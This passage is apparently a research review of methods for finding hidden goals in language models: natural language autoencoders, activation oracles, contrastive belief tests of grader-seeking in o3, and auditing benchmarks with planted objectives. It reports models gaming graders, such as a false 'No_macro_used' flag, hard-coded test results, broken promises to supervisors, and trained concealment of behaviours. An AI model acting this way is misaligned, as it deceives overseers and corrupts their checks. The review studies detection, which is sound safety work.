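Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles out of ordinary language models. To use one, an analyst runs the model under study on a prompt and copies some of its activations. She then writes a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" and puts a placeholder in front of it for each activation. In an early layer of the oracle, the program adds each copied activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder, after scaling *v* to the same length as *h*:

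*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The oracle then writes an answer. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to predict nearby words.

The oracles also worked on some models unlike any in their training. For models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

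However, somebody has to think of the right question, and the question can suggest an answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test with problems that sometimes lacked a necessary measurement. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the model could write whether or not anything was missing. An oracle that used the activations should have distinguished the two situations. The tested oracle gave the same answer in both for 53 of the 54 phrases, and reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

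### The round trip

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without questions and known answers. They score a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. An NLA therefore has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The *verbalizer* receives one activation, *h*, in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description, *z*, of four or five short passages.
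- The *reconstructor* reads only *z* and produces an activation, *ĥ*. It keeps just the layers up to the one that *h* came from, plus a final linear step.

Training minimises the *reconstruction loss*, which is the average squared distance between the two activations after scaling them to length 1:

*L* = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

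Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than guessing the average.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text cut off at random points and summarises what a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

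In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations and receives a reward of −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² for each. If one description of an activation leads to an error of 0.1 and another to 0.3, training makes the first more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

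The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the finished NLAs relied on a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

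### Why an unprompted description is stronger evidence

Suppose an analyst suspects that a model represents a user as a Russian speaker. If she asks an oracle about this, it may answer yes because the question makes the idea plausible. A verbalizer gets the same prompt for every activation, so the word "Russian" must come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own tendency to produce it, which she can measure on unrelated conversations. If "Russian" appears in 60% of the descriptions of this conversation and 1% of those of unrelated ones, the evidence favours her suspicion by 60 to 1. The oracle in the missing-information test answered yes 59% of the time when the correct answer was no. Even if it had always answered yes when that was correct, a yes would have been evidence of only 100 to 59, or about 1.7 to 1.

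An unprompted description can still be a guess, because the verbalizer is a capable language model that might recover the gist of a conversation from the activation and infer the rest. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that methods of this kind can succeed at existing benchmarks without access to the model's internals.

Some evidence suggests that descriptions of a model's activations contain information the model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3 8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, did much better from the text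 alone, so the text did contain the information.

### English prompts, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the user's mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain the Russian reply. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

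The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations that ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the language of the eventual answer appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have inferred from very faint cues that the user's first language wasn't English.

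This suggested that somebody had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such data could predict the answer's language from traces of translation in the prompt. The researchers looked for such examples and found them.

The traces would be a shortcut, since they don't justify answering an English speaker in Russian. The researchers already knew the symptom, as with the pneumonia detector that did badly at new hospitals. The descriptions suggested a cause specific enough to check outside the model. Finding the faulty data is therefore good evidence for that cause, although retraining the model without those examples would be a more direct test.

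### Misleading a grader

The second case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which was told to complete a task without using macros (reusable blocks of code). It used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

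Anyone who read the script could have seen the macro and the false statement. The descriptions added a motive, which is much harder to check than a claim about training data. A suspicious reader might have guessed the motive from the variable's name, so the verbalizer may also have based it on the name.

A later example is less open to this objection. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs found similar cases while Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8. In these cases, the model seemed to be thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

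### From "reward" to "penalty"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description captures something that affects the model's choices. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after system instructions that offered a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, though it always gave an odd one when there was no reward. It never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions.

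The researchers took a description *z* from the end of the reward instruction and changed "reward" to "penalty", which gave an edited description *z*\*. They passed both through the reconstructor, *AR*, and used the difference to change the model's activation at that one token:

Δ = *AR*(*z*\*) − *AR*(*z*)

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The setting α controls the size of the change. The researchers averaged the change over five descriptions and repeated the experiment ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers became more common than after random changes, and the model still always answered with a number.

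In a similar experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description often made the model end a couplet with "mouse" or "house". That edit contained the new rhyme, so it might simply have made the word more likely. The result of replacing "reward" with "penalty" is more interesting because that edit did not supply an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward.

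*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading, in which the change may work like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. This would show that the activation influences the choice, but it might represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain answers instead of a belief.

The result is also fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt. The researchers say the experiment appears impossible to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The reward was written in the instructions, so the experiment did not test whether a description can reveal an unexpected goal that the text never states.

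### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a description that quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain the phrase. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about the theme of the text were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about a person or other entity and 24% of claims about a detail.

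Independent researchers found the same mixture of useful and invented content in the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave a language model only the description and asked it to choose the text's real continuation from ten candidates. They also checked each claim in the description against the text before the activation:

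| NLA for | Chose the right continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column probably overstates the problem for our purposes. "The user is a Russian speaker" would count as unsupported in a conversation written entirely in English, yet it was the most useful claim in the language-switching case. A model can represent something that is false or absent from the text. But this also means an analyst can't tell from the text whether an unsupported claim reflects what the model represents or whether the verbalizer made it up.

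The reward explains why false details survive. One text in the study by Lek and colleagues gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. Any of these names indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about somebody's real name. If the true name and a false one lead to the same *ĥ*, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor the true one.

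*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured this by replacing specific claims in the Qwen descriptions, one at a time, with false ones. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share may be higher. Still, the general meaning of a description evidently mattered much more than its details.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA's own reconstructor to score descriptions of activations. The reconstructor scored an activation's description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim, it scored the original higher only 60.2% of the time. That is hard to distinguish from guessing, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

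A high FVE is therefore a poor guide to whether a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose warm start used deliberately false statements about each text, written by Claude. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation.

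Further training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose in the three NLAs they trained. Bazzani and Mossing had more success when, for the last 50 rounds of training, they added a reward for claims that a language model could verify. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward covers only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so it doesn't directly train the verbalizer to describe the model's reasoning accurately.

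### Claims that recur

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it appears in the descriptions of several tokens. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true.

This makes sense if the invented details are partly random. Suppose each of ten descriptions of a passage has a 5% chance of including a particular false detail and a 50% chance of including something the model represents throughout the passage. If the descriptions were independent, the false detail would appear at least three times in about 1% of passages, and the real detail in about 95%.

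The descriptions aren't fully independent, because neighbouring activations reflect nearly the same text and one verbalizer describes them all. It may therefore make the same mistake about the situation each time. The researchers could test this rule only on claims about the text, so we don't know how well it works for claims about motives.

The tokens at which a claim recurs can also be informative. In another test, Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, also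 suggested that the model had calculated the answer beforehand.

### Layers, writing and cost

A standard NLA reads one layer, so it can miss information that is clearer in another. In an audit of a model with a planted objective, an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms related to the objective, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this problem by feeding activations from 28 layers into the verbalizer at once.

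Writing quality also declines during training, because the reward doesn't depend on clear prose. Lek and colleagues counted about two defects per description in the released NLAs, such as unfinished sentences and contradictory statements. Stopping training earlier might make descriptions more informative as well as better written. Bazzani and Mossing found that, after the first part of training, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved maths problems, even as reconstruction improved.

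The compute needed to describe activations limits how much an analyst can read. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of much longer texts, or to run NLAs on all of a model's output during training. An analyst therefore has to choose which passages to read, which brings back some of the guesswork that an unprompted method is supposed to avoid.

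One option that takes less compute is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this worked well for detecting invented information, because signs of it were present throughout the invented passage. It worked badly for detecting secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's answer. Averaging might therefore preserve a goal that is active throughout a task but lose a brief thought about a grader.

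### From a description to a cause

A description can mention a cue and a behaviour without connecting them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict what a change to the prompt will do. An AI agent first looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigated it by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

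A second agent then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It predicted no better when given an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than when it only read the conversation. The NLA's descriptions nearly always covered both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

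The main tests used Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, and a further test on a reasoning model also found no improvement. NLAs for more capable models might still do better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, better descriptions could give an analyst more ideas about possible shortcuts, but she would still have to edit the prompt to find out which ones the model uses.

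## How does a learned goal differ from a shortcut, and what would prove one?

A shortcut links a cue to an output, as when a classifier answers "horse" because the tag is present. An analyst who suspects a shortcut can edit the prompt or erase the tag and see whether the answer changes. A learned goal may have no such cue to erase, because it links many situations to one outcome, and the model may have to act differently in each to bring that outcome about. For example, a model that pursues high scores might tamper with a test in one task, flatter the reader in another and be honest in a third because honesty scores well there. These cases need not share any cue or output.

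A model can also behave perfectly in training while pursuing the wrong thing. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play the game well, but it used that skill for something other than what its training had rewarded. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals, since both gave the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

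Moving the coin shows that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show what the agent had learned instead. It might have been trying to reach the end of the level, which would be a goal, or it might just have learned to keep moving right, which is closer to a shortcut. A level that ends on the left would help distinguish the two.

### A thousand episodes that agree

Language models face a similar ambiguity when a *grader*, an automated process that scores their outputs, provides the reward in training. Suppose that what users want and what the grader rewards agree in all 1,000 training episodes. An analyst considers two hypotheses, that the model does what users want and that it does what the grader rewards, and starts with even odds. Each episode should change her odds by the ratio

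P(behaviour | pursues grader's approval) / P(behaviour | pursues users' wishes)

Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every episode, so the likelihood ratio for each episode is 1. After 1,000 episodes, the combined ratio is 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1, and the odds are still even. More episodes of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the hypotheses, a difficulty called the *identification problem*.

Now suppose she finds cases where the two conflict, such as a programming task with a mistake in the grader's tests. If a grader-pursuing model would side with the grader in 90% of conflicts and a user-pursuing model in 10%, seeing the model side with the grader once moves the odds that it is grader-pursuing from even to 9 to 1. Three independent cases move them to 729 to 1, so she can learn more about the model's goal from three conflicts than from all of its training.

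Both kinds of model earn the same reward, so separating them is as hard in training as it is for the analyst. For the agent in the video game, developers could fix this by moving the coin around during training, so that running right is no longer enough to earn the reward. There is no equally simple fix for a model that pursues the grader's approval. When the grader and the users disagree, the model is rewarded for doing what the grader prefers, so adding such episodes would teach it to side with the grader. If the developers correct the grader so that it agrees with the users, the model's behaviour no longer shows whether it is pursuing the grader's approval or what the users want.

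### Whom does the model follow?

The easiest way to create a conflict is to describe one in the prompt. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, did this with a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training. They asked it for a random odd number but included a stray block of data in which a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

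Such tests can mislead, because a capable model may recognise them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looked loyal to users but sided with them because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either. In tests designed to bring out grader-seeking behaviour, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but reasoned openly about graders in only 30% to 32%.

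The researchers therefore changed what the model believed before testing it. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treated a certain claim as true. One set said that OpenAI's grader rewards *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer longer loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents that said the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, never how AI models responded, so the model had no example to imitate.

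Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks. If *G* is the grader, *D* is the opposing party, *f* is one style and ¬*f* is its opposite, the measure is

gap = rate of *f* (*G* wants *f*, *D* wants ¬*f*) − rate of *f* (*G* wants ¬*f*, *D* wants *f*)

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both users and the grader would have a gap of about 0, however often it used list comprehensions.

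For their main averages, the researchers converted each rate to the logarithm of its odds. This makes changes easier to see in a style that the model nearly always uses. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% is only one percentage point, but it roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99.

The experiments covered several stages of a training run that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe o3 as OpenAI released it. Across 14 coding tests and three matters of style, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another instead, the gaps changed comparatively little.

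A preference for one style of code is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete the task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
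|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had followed OpenAI's leadership, the 87% and the 9% would have been reversed. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and the same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

The 87% is close to the rate before the model had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make the late version less honest, perhaps because it had already assumed that completing the task would be rewarded. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either number alone.

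### What the contrast rules out

The documents describe both parties' preferences because describing only one party's failed in preliminary experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using list comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Similarly, a model that aims only to please users might follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Documents in which users want the opposite block that inference.

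Comparing the two copies also controls for the possibility that merely reading about a style makes a model use it more, since both copies read equal amounts about both styles. General deference to authority can't easily explain the results either, because the gaps grew mainly when one of the parties was the grader.

But the method might be biased towards the grader, for example if documents about graders are more memorable. To check this, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In one of their four tests, which used short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party that each version was trained to please. They also measured a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified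 model. These checks are fairly reassuring, although the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out every bias in the documents.

The study is good evidence that, at least in coding tasks, the late version's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but it doesn't show why. The model might value reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who examined o3's reasoning at this stage objects to calling it "just" a reward-seeker and says the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

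The test can also only check for a goal that researchers already suspect. The researchers had to choose the grader as the party to test, choose rivals for it and generate about 4,600 documents for each party and preference. If a model's real goal were to prolong conversations, a test that set graders' preferences against users' might produce a gap near 0 and would not reveal that goal. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggests that the technique could also test for flattery or secret loyalties, but testers would have to specify those in advance too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that focusing on reward leaves out similar motivations that are at least as plausible.

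### Why varied training might favour general strategies

A theory of what training tends to produce could at least suggest which goals to test for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology to track how traits spread during reinforcement learning. If training changes only how common each kind of answer is, and not the answers themselves, the equation reduces to

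Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*) / *w̄*

Here *T* is the average level of a trait, *s* is its level in one answer, *w* is how strongly training favours that answer, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and the covariance measures how much *w* and *s* rise together. Suppose two of four answers have the trait. Both of these and one other answer earn a reward of 1, and the fourth earns 0. If training favours answers in proportion to reward, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125. Dividing by *w̄* = 0.75 gives 0.17, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 67%. This happens whenever the trait correlates with reward, even if it doesn't cause the reward.

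Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. More varied training may be one such pressure, since *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A count shows why this is plausible. If 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that works in only one environment can earn reward in at most 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, that maximum falls to 10. A strategy that works in every environment can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

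In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* adds that reward-seeking must also transfer between environments more easily than the model can learn the skills specific to each one.

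However, doing what users want also works across environments. The argument is therefore a reason to expect general strategies over local habits, but we can't use it to predict which general strategy a model will learn. That could depend on where the model starts. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* argues that a model's early strategies can determine which solution it learns, because training reinforces the ones it happens to try first.

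### Nothing to stand out against

If varied training does produce a general goal, methods that look for clusters or outliers may be bad at finding it. A goal that is active on every input, like a hospital tag that appears on every scan, leaves no unaffected inputs for comparison.

The model's actions vary mostly with the task, so a program that groups behaviours would probably put the list comprehensions with other code and the broken promises with other messages to supervisors. The analyst would see several unrelated groups, each with its own reasonable explanation.

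A goal that is active only some of the time should be easier to detect. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They also cite evidence that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward, and that this distinction grew during training. An unsupervised method could in principle pick up such a difference, though the monitor was designed to detect grader awareness specifically. The contrastive test creates the variation itself, using two copies of a model with different beliefs about the grader, so the goal doesn't have to vary on its own.

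### One goal or many habits?

There may also be no unified goal to find. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing language models through *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what a model does and that particular contexts can activate. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish in the centre of its view, without having a goal of keeping the room clean. On this view, a language model could have thousands of such patterns and nothing that coordinates them.

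Some cheating fits this description well. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, which earns reward but which the model could do without representing a grader. This habit is a shortcut with a recurring cue and output, so the methods in the earlier sections have a better chance of finding it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position in between, describing the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the result of a general drive to do well in training and evaluations.

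The contrastive results count against the simplest version of the many-habits view. Fixed habits that earned reward in the past shouldn't change when a model reads that graders now prefer list comprehensions, but the late version of o3 changed its behavior in several coding tests, and its honesty changed too. Still, "work out what the grader wants" could itself be a habit that only coding tasks activate. Højmark and colleagues allow for this by defining reward-seeking relative to a particular kind of input, since a model might reason about graders when it writes code but follow simple rules for pleasing users when it chats. Running the same test on medical advice or ordinary conversation would show how far the tendency extends.

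## Do these methods find objectives planted on purpose?

The contrastive test of o3 needed a suspected goal. An *auditing test* checks whether a method can work without one. Researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, called the *target*, and an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is tries to find it. The investigator is now often an AI agent. Unlike a person, an agent can repeat the same test hundreds of times without remembering the answer, so researchers can compare its success with different tools.

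### Fifty-two invented preferences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a test to see whether the unprompted descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) help in an audit. They audited a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. The variant learned to do this in two stages. In the first, its training text included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

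An investigator could easily notice the chocolate without learning why it was there. The researchers therefore counted a run as a success only if the agent's report established the root cause, that the target knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about earlier work on this target. It could talk to the target, and in some runs it could also use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or search the target's training data.

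| Training data the agent could search | Effect of an NLA on finding the root cause | Effect of an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% to 15% of runs succeeded, against under 3% without an NLA | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage | No benefit, because searching alone worked well | No reliable improvement |

The SAE contained features for single biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents cited no feature for the idea of reward-model bias in their reports. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the successful SAE had mostly been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, so they trained both their SAE and their NLA on generic text.

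In a typical successful run with an NLA, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of the target's activations. Some of these identified the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the biases they had already noticed to a common cause. It didn't significantly raise the number of biases they found.

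Agents that could search only the first stage's data did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. Those with only the first stage's data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. This is a good result for searching the data, but these agents had already guessed that reward models were involved.

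### How much did the descriptions discover?

The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents, even though its own training text included none of them. The NLA may therefore have been drawing out information that the SAE never had. This doesn't make the test unfair, because a real developer would have the same advantage.

The choice of layer is a more serious problem. An NLA from a later layer missed the objective, although it often mentioned specific biases. The researchers chose the layer that worked because previous research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have no such reason to pick that layer, although she could train NLAs on several layers if she had the resources.

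The grading may also have favoured NLAs a little. The researchers thought an earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from inside the target, so they added a clause to correct this, then adjusted the rubric until its grades matched their own on 22 reports. This seems reasonable, but the new clause rewards the kind of evidence NLAs produce.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for one run, but an auditor can run the agent many times. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. With a 3% chance, at least one would succeed 26% of the time. In a real audit, the auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports were right, without a grader who knew the answer. Anthropic calls the target a "toy model of misalignment" and says it interprets the results cautiously.

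Introspection adapters produced nearly the opposite pattern. These are small sets of added weights that make a model describe its own trained behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then applied it to a copy of the reward-model target built on Llama 3.3 70B. Across 100 general questions, the copy reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated that it was trying to score well with reward models. The adapter had learned to make models report their behaviours, which may not be enough to make them report the objective behind those behaviours.

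### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

A method that works on one target may fail on the next. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 56 targets built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others need a particular context. For example, some targets subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

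Half of the targets learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. Many then revealed it when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the stricter training also marked answers that revealed it as bad. Each behaviour therefore has four versions, one for each combination of planting method and hiding method.

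The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten predictions at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

Three of the tools get the target to write something other than an ordinary answer. *Text completion* gives it raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. *User sampling* has it write the user's next message. *Prefilling* forces its answer to begin with chosen words. Each tool had a plain version, in which the agent wrote the inputs, and a second version, in which an auxiliary model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results.

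| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without an auxiliary model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

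The best tools therefore needed no access to the target's internals. Shenoy and colleagues report that their introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their own comparison. The 59% is close to the 58.0% in the table.

The overall average combines very different results for the two kinds of planting. Text completion with an auxiliary model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained targets with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stricter training. The overall rate of 58.0% therefore implies an average of only about 31% for the conversation-trained targets. A target trained on documents may just write similar documents when it gets raw text to continue. If a model learned its goal from rewards instead, there might be no such documents to reproduce.

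Tools for inspecting the target's internals helped only under some conditions. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained targets with the milder training, but made the agent slightly worse on all targets with the stricter training.

SAEs helped little overall, but they made a large difference with a target model trained on documents, which was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Unsupervised discovery should provide hints like these. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with text completion and prefilling with an auxiliary model.

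AuditBench did not include NLAs, but Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tried one on AuditBench's document-trained targets in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. The NLA rarely mentioned the planted behaviour unless they first forced the target's answer to begin with words about hiding a secret goal. Although they asked the NLA no question, choosing that opening meant already assuming that there was a secret to find.

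### Evidence the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. This probably explains much of the benefit of the auxiliary model, which generated varied inputs without needing the agent to supply them.

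In other cases, the agents saw the evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An SAE feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating.

Tools could also mislead the agent. Steering targets towards honesty often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then spent its time investigating.

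### The same behaviour, planted in seven ways

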